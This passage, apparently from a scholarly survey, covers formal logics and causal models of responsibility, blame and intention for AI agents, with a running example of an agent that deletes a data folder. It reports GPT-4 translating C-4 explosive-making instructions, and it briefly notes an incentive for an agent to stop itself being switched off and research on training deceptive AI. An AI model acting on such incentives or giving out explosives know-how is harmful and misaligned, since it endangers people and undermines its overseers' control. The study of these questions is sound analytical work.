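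It is safer to weaken only the active forms. For active informational responsibility, one of Ramírez Abarca's suggestions is:

K[a]φ ∧ ◇K¬[a]φ

This requires that the agent knowingly guaranteed φ and could have knowingly done something that did not guarantee it. The agent with the old disk meets this condition. The drawback is that an agent can then be actively responsible without being passively responsible. Another option is to compare probabilities, as Broersen does in defining attempts. Deleting the folder made the loss certain, while leaving it alone had only a 0.001 chance of causing it.

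### Four levels of obligation and three degrees of blame

Responsibility earns blame only if the agent ought to have acted otherwise. Let ψ be "the data survive". Ramírez Abarca distinguishes four levels, from the most serious context to the least:

- Level 1: the agent ought to see to ψ both objectively and subjectively.
- Level 2: it ought to do so only subjectively.
- Level 3: it ought to do so only objectively.
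- Level 4: it ought to do so in neither sense. Failing to see to ψ then earns no blame, and seeing to it earns no praise, unless the agent had an obligation to bring about ¬ψ.

Subjective obligations rank above objective ones because an agent always knows that it has them and can knowingly meet them.

Within each of the first three levels, blame has three degrees. It is low if the agent is only causally responsible for ¬ψ, middle if it is also informationally responsible, and high if it is motivationally responsible too. For example, a driver who fails to stop at the crossing gets low blame if a hacker has secretly swapped the brake and the accelerator, and high blame if the driver chose not to stop. Praise for seeing to ψ has the same three degrees, but it does not mirror blame exactly, since a driver who stops for schoolchildren does not usually receive special praise.

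With the values from the previous discussion of obligation (1 for freeing space safely, 0 for archiving and −10 for losing the data), an agent that deletes to free space gets these verdicts:

| | Level of obligation | Highest category of responsibility | Blame for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 1 | Motivational, active | High, at the most serious level |
| Original case, (delete, skip) | 4 | Motivational, passive | None |
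| Variant B, only copy | 3 | Causal, active | Low |

In the original case, neither deleting nor archiving dominates the other, so the agent has no obligation to preserve the data. This verdict is hard to accept, because it implies that even a saboteur who is almost certain that the backup program will skip the folder is not to blame.

Adding the ought based on expected utility, as Ramírez Abarca proposes, would help. The extension gives eight combinations of obligations instead of four. Ramírez Abarca illustrates it with ten miners trapped in one of two shafts that are about to flood. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither saves nine. Rescuers who are 91 per cent sure that the miners are in shaft A expect to save 9.1 by blocking it, so they ought to block it. If they are wrong and all ten die, they deserve less blame than they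 would have without that obligation. In the disk example, an agent that thinks it only 90 per cent likely that the program will copy the folder ought to archive it. Deleting it would then break an obligation, and the agent could be blamed.

Ramírez Abarca uses the scale to compare only agents with the same kind of responsibility, and leaves open how active and passive responsibility compare across degrees. In one example, a gambler can take a certain 10 roubles, play for the same amount, or quit with nothing. If he plays because taking the certain money seems cowardly, and loses, his blame is high but passive, although he intended to win. If he intends to take the money but someone forces him to quit, his blame is middle but active. Some people would judge him less harshly in the first case.

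### Guilty states of mind in IEAUST

Ramírez Abarca also proposes formulas for the law's guilty states of mind. For an offence that consists in bringing about ¬ψ, acting purposely is:

□K(⊙[a]ψ ∨ ⊙ˢ[a]ψ) ∧ K[a]¬ψ ∧ I[a]¬ψ

The formula for acting knowingly is the formula for purpose without the last part. Because of the side-effect result, an agent in variant A that deletes the folder only to free space satisfies the formula for purpose, although under the Model Penal Code a person in its position would have acted only knowingly. The first part of the formula requires the agent to know before choosing that it has the obligation, so ignorance of the rule is always an excuse. Broersen's main formulas do not allow this excuse.

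The formula for recklessness uses a belief operator B. Let θ be "the folder is deleted". The agent must believe that it ought to see to ψ, see to θ in circumstances where doing so always brings about ¬ψ, and satisfy:

B◇([a]θ → ¬ψ)

This last condition should express awareness of a risk, but it is too easy to meet. A conditional is true whenever its first part is false, and [a]θ is false on any history where the agent archives the folder. An agent that believes it could archive the folder therefore meets the condition, even if it is certain that a duplicate exists. In variant B, an administrator with a well-founded but false belief in a duplicate would count as reckless. A better condition is ¬B¬□([a]θ → ¬ψ), which requires the agent to assign some probability to a situation where deletion always destroys the data. This condition still does not show whether the risk was substantial or unjustified.

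The formula for negligence refers to what a reasonable agent would have known about the obligation and the effect of deletion. In variant B, the administrator is negligent if a reasonable person would have known that there was no duplicate.

### Proofs and open questions

Ramírez Abarca proved that the axioms of IEAUST are sound, meaning that every formula derivable from them is true at every index of every model. In 2023 it was still an open question whether the axioms are also complete, meaning that every formula that is true in this way can be derived from them. Failing to derive a formula from the axioms therefore does not show that it has a counterexample.

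Ramírez Abarca did prove completeness for a variant in which each history has two independent values, one for objective obligations and one for subjective ones. The variant has to drop this axiom:

⊙ˢ[a]φ → ¬⊙[a]¬φ

The axiom prevents objective and subjective obligations from conflicting. Without it, an agent might have an objective obligation to preserve the data and a subjective obligation to destroy them, and would violate one whatever it did. The completeness proof covers a logic without the axiom, so blame can be unavoidable in that logic, unlike in the intended one.

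Ramírez Abarca also left open whether any algorithm can decide if a formula of IEAUST is satisfiable, and how long such an algorithm would take. Later results cover smaller or different languages. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) deals with choice and obligation, and Rong and Ding add time, but neither includes IEAUST's intention operator.

Investigators of a single incident can evaluate all six formulas in a finite model without a general algorithm. But they must first specify the agent's target, and IEAUST has no rule for inferring it from the agent's actions.

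## Inferring intention from what an agent would have done otherwise

A rival approach defines intention by what the agent would have done in other circumstances, instead of treating it as a basic operator. The disk agent deleted the folder to free space if it would have had no reason to delete it had the space been about to become free anyway. Losing the data was not its reason if it would have deleted the folder even if the data had been certain to disappear anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, apply this idea to trained systems. They consider BDI logics unsuitable for this because those logics usually take intention as given and are hard to combine with statistical learning.

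### Adding beliefs and utilities to a causal model

The approach takes the structural causal models that Halpern and Pearl use to define causation and adds what the agent values. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced such a model, the structural causal influence model (SCIM). A SCIM has chance, decision and utility variables. The agent's policy supplies the decision, and equations determine the other variables. All randomness comes from outside variables, and a setting assigns each of these a value. Together, the policy and the setting determine every other value.

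For variant A, the model needs a decision (delete or archive) and three variables that depend on it: whether the folder is off the disk, whether space is free and whether the data are lost. Deleting the folder makes all three true, and archiving it makes all three false. In the original case, the backup program's behaviour becomes part of the setting, because Ward and colleagues' definition covers a single decision.

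A SCIM can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be, and intention depends on the agent's beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he does not intend this death, although he wants his uncle dead.

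### Blame as a difference in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as three components of moral responsibility. They define the last two and leave open how to combine all three. Their measure of blame starts from how much more likely action a made the outcome φ than an alternative a′ would have:

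δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

If the disk agent deletes the folder when it could have archived it, δ for the loss is 1 in variant A. In the original case, δ is the probability that the backup program skips the folder, and in variant B it is the probability that the folder is the only copy. The measure therefore varies with the size of risks that the formulas for informational responsibility either leave out or treat alike.

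An alternative that would have cost the agent a great deal reduces the blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by

(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is the cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative. Suppose that archiving costs the disk agent 1 more than deleting does. With N = 4, its blame for the loss in variant A falls from 1 to 0.75, and with N = 100 only to 0.99. Whoever assesses the case chooses N, and with it how far costs excuse.

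The assessor can also choose whose probabilities to use. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may believe that it is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge this doctor by the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading the warnings. This allows the formal account to cover negligence, although someone still has to decide what the agent should have known.

Blame is difficult to assign in groups. If each of many fishermen is confident that the others will overfish, each can expect his own restraint to make almost no difference, so each has a degree of blame close to 0 when the stock collapses. Yet the group, considered as a single agent, has a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame using Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, but do not work this out.

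### Responsibility without intention

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody might be responsible in such cases. In a firing squad of ten, each shooter may be certain that the other nine will fire. None of them raises the probability of the prisoner's death, so a test based only on that probability clears them all. On Beckers's definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and, by the agent's own estimate, at least one of these conditions holds:

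- Another action would have made the outcome less likely.
- Another action would have left the outcome equally likely, but would have made the agent less likely to cause it.

Each shooter meets the second condition, because holding fire would have left the death to the others.

Another of Beckers's examples shows why the probability of the outcome takes priority. An assassin can turn on a switch that guarantees an explosion. If he leaves it off, the bomb explodes only if a colleague turns on a different switch, which he thinks is 60 per cent likely. Because of the wiring, his leaving the switch off would then count as one of the causes. Turning it on lowers the probability that his own choice causes the explosion from 60 to 40 per cent, but raises the probability of an explosion from 60 to 100 per cent. An earlier definition by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees uses only the probability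 of causing the outcome, so it would excuse him.

Beckers tests for causation with a version of the NESS test that follows the chain of causes from the action to the outcome. The test also requires that some alternative action would not have produced the outcome along the same chain or part of it. In the case of the disk that failed at eleven, the command scheduled for midnight is not a cause, because the deletion never ran. Beckers prefers this test to Halpern and Pearl's partly because of a case in which a gang leader orders his followers to join him in shooting someone. They all fire at once, and any one bullet would have killed. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts only the leader as a cause of the death, because the followers' shots depend on his order, while Beckers's test counts the followers too. The same reasoning would apply to software agents that carry out a manager's order together.

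At (delete, skip), the disk agent is responsible for the loss if it thought there was any chance that the backup program would skip the folder. In variant B, it is responsible for losing the only copy if it thought there was any chance that no duplicate existed. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weighted increase in the probability of causing it. A 30 per cent risk therefore counts the same whether it comes from an unreliable backup program or a missing duplicate.

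Beckers makes the definition easy to apply to AI systems by assuming that a system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. This avoids the question of whether a deterministic program has real choices. He also leaves intention to future work, so under the definition, an agent that wants space and a saboteur with the same beliefs are equally responsible.

### What the agent was trying to affect

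Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do distinguish them. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility, and suppose that certain variables would take the values that the agent's action gives them, whatever it did. If some alternative action would then be at least as good, and no smaller set of variables would have this effect, the agent intended to affect those variables.

The intentions an assessor infers depend on which alternatives the assessor compares with the agent's choice. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the assessor compares this with having no job, the man intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the assessor compares it with another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her.

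They add that the intended result must be the best one the agent considered possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the better result, so the surgeon intends survival even if the patient dies.

Under their definition, what an agent intends also depends on how the modeller divides events into variables. In a version of the trolley problem, diverting a trolley onto a loop of track saves five people only because the trolley hits a man there. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, that person intends the death too. Likewise, if one variable covered both "the folder is off the disk" and "the data are lost", the disk agent would intend the loss in variant A, where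 the two always occur together.

### Three refinements

Ward and colleagues keep the comparison with alternatives but apply it directly to outcomes. As a first approximation, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still have one if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

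The approximation fails when an agent has several reasons, none sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. If just one of these outcomes were guaranteed, keeping the money would still be less attractive than giving it. The second version therefore lets an intended outcome be part of a set of outcomes that together pass the test. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes. Otherwise Alice would also count as intending to receive the charity's newsletter, since the set would still pass with it added to her three reasons.

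The third version restricts the guarantee to particular settings. For example, a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that, even though the spy wanted it to happen. The sets of settings must therefore also be minimal, which excludes settings where the agent's action made no difference.

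In the formal definition, π is the policy that the agent follows and π̂ is an alternative from a reference set. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y, the setting belongs to the set W in which that outcome receives a guarantee, and

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with each outcome in Y guaranteed in its settings W]

Here E[U] is expected utility, and an outcome is "guaranteed" if it has the value it would have had under π. Each outcome in Y can have its own set of settings. No proper subset of Y, or of any of these sets of settings, may satisfy the inequality.

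### Freeing space and losing data

Suppose the agent in variant A receives utility 1 if space is free and 0 otherwise. Deleting the folder gives it utility 1. The table shows the utility it would get from archiving under different guarantees.

| Guaranteed outcome | Utility of archiving | As good as deleting? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Data lost | 0 | No |
| Space free | 1 | Yes |
| Space free and data lost | 1 | Yes, but not minimal |

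The agent therefore intends to free space and does not intend to lose the data. It also intends to remove the folder from the disk, since guaranteeing the removal would free the space, so the definition covers means as well as ends. Under IEAUST, however, the agent does intend to lose the data, because it knew that the loss would follow.

An administrator who receives utility 1 only if the records are gone intends the loss and does not intend to free space. An administrator who values the loss and the freed space at 1 each receives 2 from deleting the records. Archiving them matches that only if both results are guaranteed, so this administrator intends both.

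The definition also handles a saboteur who is unsure of success. In the original case, suppose the saboteur receives a utility of 1 if the data are lost and assigns probability 0.1 to the backup program skipping the folder. Deleting then has an expected utility of 0.1. Archiving would match this if the loss were guaranteed in the setting where the program skips the folder, so at (delete, skip) the saboteur intentionally causes the loss. The same calculation applies to the distant gunman and to a saboteur in variant B who hopes the folder is the only copy. IEAUST did not count the saboteur in variant B as motivationally responsible.

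Minimality can, however, exclude a real motive. Suppose that an administrator values free space at 1 and the loss of some embarrassing records at 0.2. Deleting is worth 1.2, and archiving would be worth only 1 even if it were guaranteed to free the space, so the administrator intends both results. Now suppose that deleting also takes effort, which lowers its utility by 0.3 to 0.9. Guaranteed space is then enough to make archiving better, so the loss drops out of the minimal set and counts as a side effect, even though the administrator wants the records gone just as much as before.

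All these verdicts also depend on utilities for situations that may never arise. Ashton (2021) raises this problem for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. He asks what utility a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance would get from a payout without an explosion. In variant A, space is free exactly when the data are lost, so the utilities of an agent that values space and one that values the loss differ only in situations that cannot occur.

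### Causation and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The proof relies on the set of settings being minimal. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, so a minimal set would not include that setting. The outcome must therefore depend on the decision in every setting in the set, which makes the decision a but-for cause.

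It follows that agents cannot intentionally cause what they believe they cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lacks this property. Suppose that the disk agent can free 50 gigabytes by deleting the folder, but that occasionally a maintenance program frees 500 gigabytes whatever the agent does. The agent intends to affect how much space is free, and 500 gigabytes is the best result it considers possible. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends to free 500 gigabytes, which it cannot influence, and does not intend to free 50, even though it deletes the folder to free them. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends to free 50 gigabytes and does not intend to free 500.

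The same property has a drawback in the earlier case of the intruder's program, which deletes the folder if anyone tries to archive it. Suppose an administrator knows about the program, wants the records gone and deletes the folder himself. On this definition, he does not intentionally cause the loss, because the records would be lost either way. On Beckers's definition he is still responsible, because if he had tried to archive the folder, the intruder's program would have caused the loss instead.

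The definition also connects intention with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalised these as instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive on a variable if it could change its expected utility by controlling that variable separately from the other effects of its decision. For a robot sent to fetch coffee, the variable might be whether someone switches the robot off before it gets back.

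Both notions have the same graphical test. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal graph contains a path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. For every graph with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent does intentionally cause the outcome. In variant A, a path runs from the decision through free space to utility, but none runs through the loss of the data. Anyone who accepts that graph can therefore rule out an intention to destroy the data without knowing the equations or probabilities. If the graph did contain a path through the loss, it would show only that such an intention was possible.

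### Ashton's criteria and oblique intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew criteria from criminal law for judging definitions like these. Under these criteria, an agent can intend only results that it foresees, based on its own beliefs. It can intend a result that is unlikely or never happens. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it, and intending a future action requires a commitment to perform it. An agent can also obliquely intend side effects.

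Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets all of these except the last, which they exclude because they want to capture only direct intent. The claim about success needs a qualification. If the saboteur deletes the folder and the backup program copies it, the saboteur does not intentionally cause anything about the data in that setting, because the data survive either way. An investigator must look for the attempted destruction in the other setting that the saboteur considered possible.

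Ashton's own definition of direct intent is much broader. The agent must have had a choice and foreseen that its action could cause the result. It must also either have aimed at the result or have had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this last condition by arguing that courts infer intent from conduct in the same way, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Taken literally, the definition means the disk agent directly intends the loss in all three versions of the example, since archiving is always safer. It also means the man who bombs his own plane directly intends to kill the passengers, although Ashton uses that case to illustrate oblique intent.

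Ashton's definition of oblique intent is more useful. It supplements Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, on which the bomber intends the explosion and the payout but not the deaths. Once an agent intends some result, it obliquely intends a side effect if the side effect has a probability above a threshold C, given either of these:

- the agent's action
- the agent's action and the success of its plan

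The second option covers unreliable methods. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the plan works. Under a similar rule in English law, a jury may infer an intention to kill from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. The Law Commission proposed assessing that certainty by assuming that the defendant's plan succeeds.

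Combining this with Ward and colleagues' definition reproduces the law's distinction between the two administrators in variant A, since the one who only wants space intends the loss obliquely. In variant B, the verdict depends on whether the administrator's estimate of the risk exceeds C, which must be close to 1 to match "virtually certain". Oblique intent can still apply too broadly. For example, a father who throws his child from a burning house may be certain that the fall will cause serious injury. Ashton cites a proposal to exempt people whose purpose is to avoid the kind of result they cause.

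### Testing behaviour without a utility function

Investigators usually cannot read a trained system's utilities or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition of intention that requires neither. They represent the system by a policy oracle, which maps each possible change in the environment to the policy the system would then follow. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would switch to a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed, subject to the same minimality conditions as before.

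An investigator could rerun the disk agent after arranging for 50 gigabytes to become free whatever it does. If the agent then leaves the folder alone, that is evidence that it originally deleted the folder to free space. In a separate run, the investigator could arrange for the data to be lost whatever the agent does. An agent that only wants space will still delete the folder, but one that wants to destroy the data will no longer have a reason to.

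Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is robust optimality, which means that the system maximises its expected utility under every possible change to its environment. The second is that the agent departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. Without the second assumption, the disk agent might still delete the folder once space is free, because deleting and archiving are then equally good for it, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had never intended to free space.

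Robust optimality is a very strong assumption, because it covers changes that the system never encountered in training. Without this assumption, a change in behaviour need not reflect a goal. The behavioural definition applies to anything that adapts, including a three-line script that deletes old files whenever a disk is nearly full. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, but they consider the definition more appropriate for systems that can be modelled more accurately as rational agents.

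### A coin, an ambulance and a banana

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained on the standard version, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, ran to the end and ignored coins placed elsewhere, even one directly in front of it. Guaranteeing that it would get the coin did not change its policy, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many positions did change course when the coin was in front of it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every minimal set of outcomes, which they considered infeasible, so the experiment shows only that the coin by itself was not a sufficient reason for the first agent.

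They also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its original reply to make the user seek medical help.

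In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user suggested a banana but continued if the user suggested an apple, so "banana" passed the test for intention and "apple" did not. The researchers then told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, as an agent with an instrumental goal would.

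These demonstrations use one exchange per condition, so they do not show how reliably the model behaved this way. They also depend on a judgement about when two replies differ, because a language model rarely produces the same wording twice. Ward and colleagues counted a change of policy only when the meaning changed.

### A refusal that looks like a motive

In one case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user made the same request but added "I already know how to make C-4", the model refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge had changed the model's behaviour, so a naive application of the definition absurdly implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4.

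Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have realised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis did not realise that the pedestrian was his uncle. In that case, the investigators were wrong about what GPT-4 believed, and it did not intend to teach the user. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the mention of an explosive may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. They suggest that, in this second case, GPT-4 may really have intended to teach the user at first.

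A useful control could be a prompt in which the user writes "I don't know how to make C-4". If GPT-4 also refused then, the refusal would depend on the mention of the explosive and not on what the user knew. More generally, a sentence in a prompt gives the system new information and may change how it weighs its goals, but it can guarantee an outcome in the system's own model, as the definition requires, only if the system relies on it. A disk agent that reads "50 gigabytes will be free by noon" might delete the folder anyway because it does not trust the message. It would be safer to free the space and let the agent measure it.

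### Later uses and remaining doubts

Anyone asking what a language-model agent would have done must decide when a reply has really changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes comparing actions by their meaning. The method assigns the observed action to a category, such as "deletes the folder" or "asks for permission". It then infers which random factors could have led to that category, holds them fixed while changing the situation, and works out which category would have resulted. It translates that category back into a possible action. The result describes what the agent would have done on that particular occasion, whereas rerunning the model with a new prompt mixes the effect of the change with chance. But someone has to choose the categories, and one as broad as "frees space" would hide the difference between deleting one folder and wiping the disk.

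It is also doubtful whether a system that never predicts the results of its actions can have intentions. Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent to favour actions that have led to reward, without building a model of their consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) tests such agents against a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which people intend a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. Reward for a result could count as wanting it, and training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that produce it. The paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition applies whether or not the agent has beliefs, but their subjective definition requires the agent to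 have its own causal model.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) takes a closely related definition from an earlier paper by Ward and others on deception and applies it to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is then intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This shifts the question from the agent's intention to the developers', which is easier to establish because developers leave documents and can answer questions. But if a company builds a disk agent to free space and training produces one that seeks out and destroys records, the design was innocent, and only a test of the trained agent could reveal that its aim differs from the developers'.

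## Checking a trained policy against these definitions

An investigator testing a trained agent must start with its policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions. Some researchers turn the agent's decision problem into a STIT tree and use the tree to work out the agent's duties. Others measure how strongly the policy favours an outcome and treat a high score as evidence of intent. Both groups describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state after each action. It usually assigns a reward to each state. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible over time, normally giving later rewards less weight.

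### Unrolling a decision process into a tree

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic called expected act utilitarianism (EAU), which interprets STIT formulas over MDPs. To build the tree, they unroll the MDP from its starting state:

- The starting state becomes the first moment, and every later visit to a state becomes a new moment. An agent that returns to the same state passes through two different moments, because its past has changed.
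- Each action available in a state becomes a choice cell at the corresponding moment, containing the histories that can still follow.
- The MDP's transition probabilities become the probabilities of moving from one moment to the next.
- The value of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) suggests adding Horty and Pacuit's action types to the tree, because a single MDP action, such as "delete", corresponds to a different choice cell at each moment where it is available.

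EAU can also express probabilities, with P≥0.9(φ) meaning that φ has a probability of at least 0.9. If the backup program skips the folder 999 times in 1,000, deleting the folder guarantees that the loss has a probability of at least 0.999, though it does not guarantee the loss itself. The agent therefore sees to it that the loss is very likely. EAU takes its probabilities from the model of the environment, whereas Broersen's probabilistic logic uses the agent's own beliefs, so in EAU an agent cannot get a better verdict by underestimating a danger.

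The translation loses two things that earlier definitions relied on. An MDP has only one agent, so the backup program becomes part of the environment's randomness. At (delete, skip), its failure to copy the folder is a chance event like a power cut, so the tree cannot assign the program a share of responsibility. The agent in an MDP also always knows which state it is in. A modeller can therefore represent variant B only by treating the existence of a duplicate as a chance event, although whether one exists is already settled and the agent just doesn't know. Makarova and Abbas leave agents with incomplete information to future work.

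### Reading a duty from the best policy

In EAU, an agent ought to see to whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. This has the same form as Horty's definition, but the ranking of actions uses expected value instead of dominance. The quality of an action K at moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′)

where the sum covers every moment m′ to which K can lead, and the maximum covers the actions K′ available there. An action is therefore worth what the agent can expect if it always acts as well as possible afterwards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas showed in earlier work that the actions that are optimal in the tree are exactly those that are optimal in the MDP.

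Suppose that in variant B a duplicate exists with probability 0.5, and that the agent can also search for it at a cost of 0.1 before deciding. As before, freeing space safely is worth 1, archiving 0 and losing the data −10. Ignoring discounting, the three possible first actions have these qualities:

- Delete at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5
- Archive at once: 0
- Search first: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.4

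The last figure assumes that the agent deletes the folder if it finds a duplicate and archives it if it does not. Searching is the only optimal first action, so the agent ought to search. But it has no duty at this moment to see to it that the data survive, because searching does not guarantee that they will. The agent could find no duplicate and still delete the folder.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a strategic ought for such cases, also modelled on one of Horty's. An agent strategically ought to see to φ if every optimal strategy guarantees φ, where an optimal strategy takes only optimal actions at every moment. The best strategy here is to search and then delete only if a duplicate exists. This guarantees that the data survive, so the agent strategically ought to preserve them. The strategic version suits trained agents better because reinforcement learning produces a whole policy, and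 the quality of its first step depends on the later ones.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, and 30 per cent of its moves go in the wrong direction. The policy that earns the most reward takes the shortest route. The designers also want the drone to have at least a 0.75 probability of avoiding a children's playground. They built a program that checks whether an agent has a given strategic obligation, and it can handle MDPs with tens of thousands of states. If the highest-reward policy does not satisfy the requirement, a second program adjusts the policy gradually until it does.

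### When the reward is wrong

If an agent's duties are derived from its reward, an agent that maximises that reward perfectly can never violate them, however badly the reward was chosen. Suppose a company rewards the disk agent for free space and gives no weight to the data. In variant A, the only optimal action is then to delete the folder, which guarantees that the data are lost. By definition, the agent ought to see to it that the data are lost, and it violates this duty if it archives the folder instead.

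Makarova and Abbas avoid this by separating the mission reward, which describes the agent's task, from the normative reward, from which the agent's duties would follow. They never write down the normative reward. They want the policy that earns the most mission reward among those that satisfy the norms. Their example is a robot that helps an elderly person to shower, take medication and have breakfast. A mission reward for speed might favour the quickest order, but custom may require breakfast to follow the shower and medication to follow breakfast, except on fasting days. It may also be acceptable for the person to linger over coffee.

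In practice, the designers express the norm as a logical formula and leave the normative reward implicit. Makarova and Abbas justify this by citing earlier research, which showed that some requirements in a related temporal logic cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state. They suspect the same is true of their own logic. A designer could instead assign values to entire histories, but the rule for deciding which histories are best would itself be a logical formula. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the basic premise of obligation in STIT, that duties derive from values.

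Separating the rewards protects the agent's duties from mistakes in the mission reward, but someone still has to write the formula for those duties and choose its threshold. Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often base such thresholds on component failure rates and a wider argument about what level of safety is acceptable. A formula is at least easier to inspect and dispute than a set of numerical rewards.

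A probabilistic duty also applies to a policy, not to a single outcome. If the company requires the data to survive with a probability of at least 0.99, an agent whose policy achieves 0.995 has met its duty even if the data are lost. But a policy that falls below 0.99 violates the duty even if the data happen to survive. An investigator therefore has to examine what the policy would have done across many possible runs.

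### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas also give an algorithm for finding a policy that satisfies such a constraint. Suppose the constraint is that the agent must reach some outcome with a probability of at least λ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find an initial policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. At a given state, calculate the probability of reaching the outcome if the agent takes each available action once and then follows its current policy.
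3. Discard every action for which this probability is below λ.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat this for all states until no more changes occur.

They offer a proof that the algorithm always stops at a policy that satisfies the constraint and can't be improved by any permitted change at a single state. This guarantees only a local optimum, because changing the actions at several states together might do better. In one test with a six-state model of a robot, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while an exhaustive search found one with a value of 78.71. Letting the algorithm sometimes choose a permitted action at random can help it escape a local optimum. Under a stricter constraint, which required the robot to reach a goal without entering a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42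 of 100 runs with the most successful setting.

The proof also has a gap. The constraint concerns the probability of success from the starting state, but step 3 compares λ with the probability from the state the algorithm is examining. Suppose a company requires the disk agent to store some data safely with a probability of at least 0.5. The agent first sends the data over a connection that loses them half the time. If they arrive, it can use a slow method that always stores them safely or a fast method that earns more reward but fails half the time. With the slow method, the overall probability of success is 0.5, so the policy satisfies the constraint. Once the data have arrived, the fast method has a 0.5 chance of success, so it passes the test in step 3. The algorithm adopts it, which lowers the overall probability to 0.25. Checking the probability from the starting state after every change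 would prevent this.

### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

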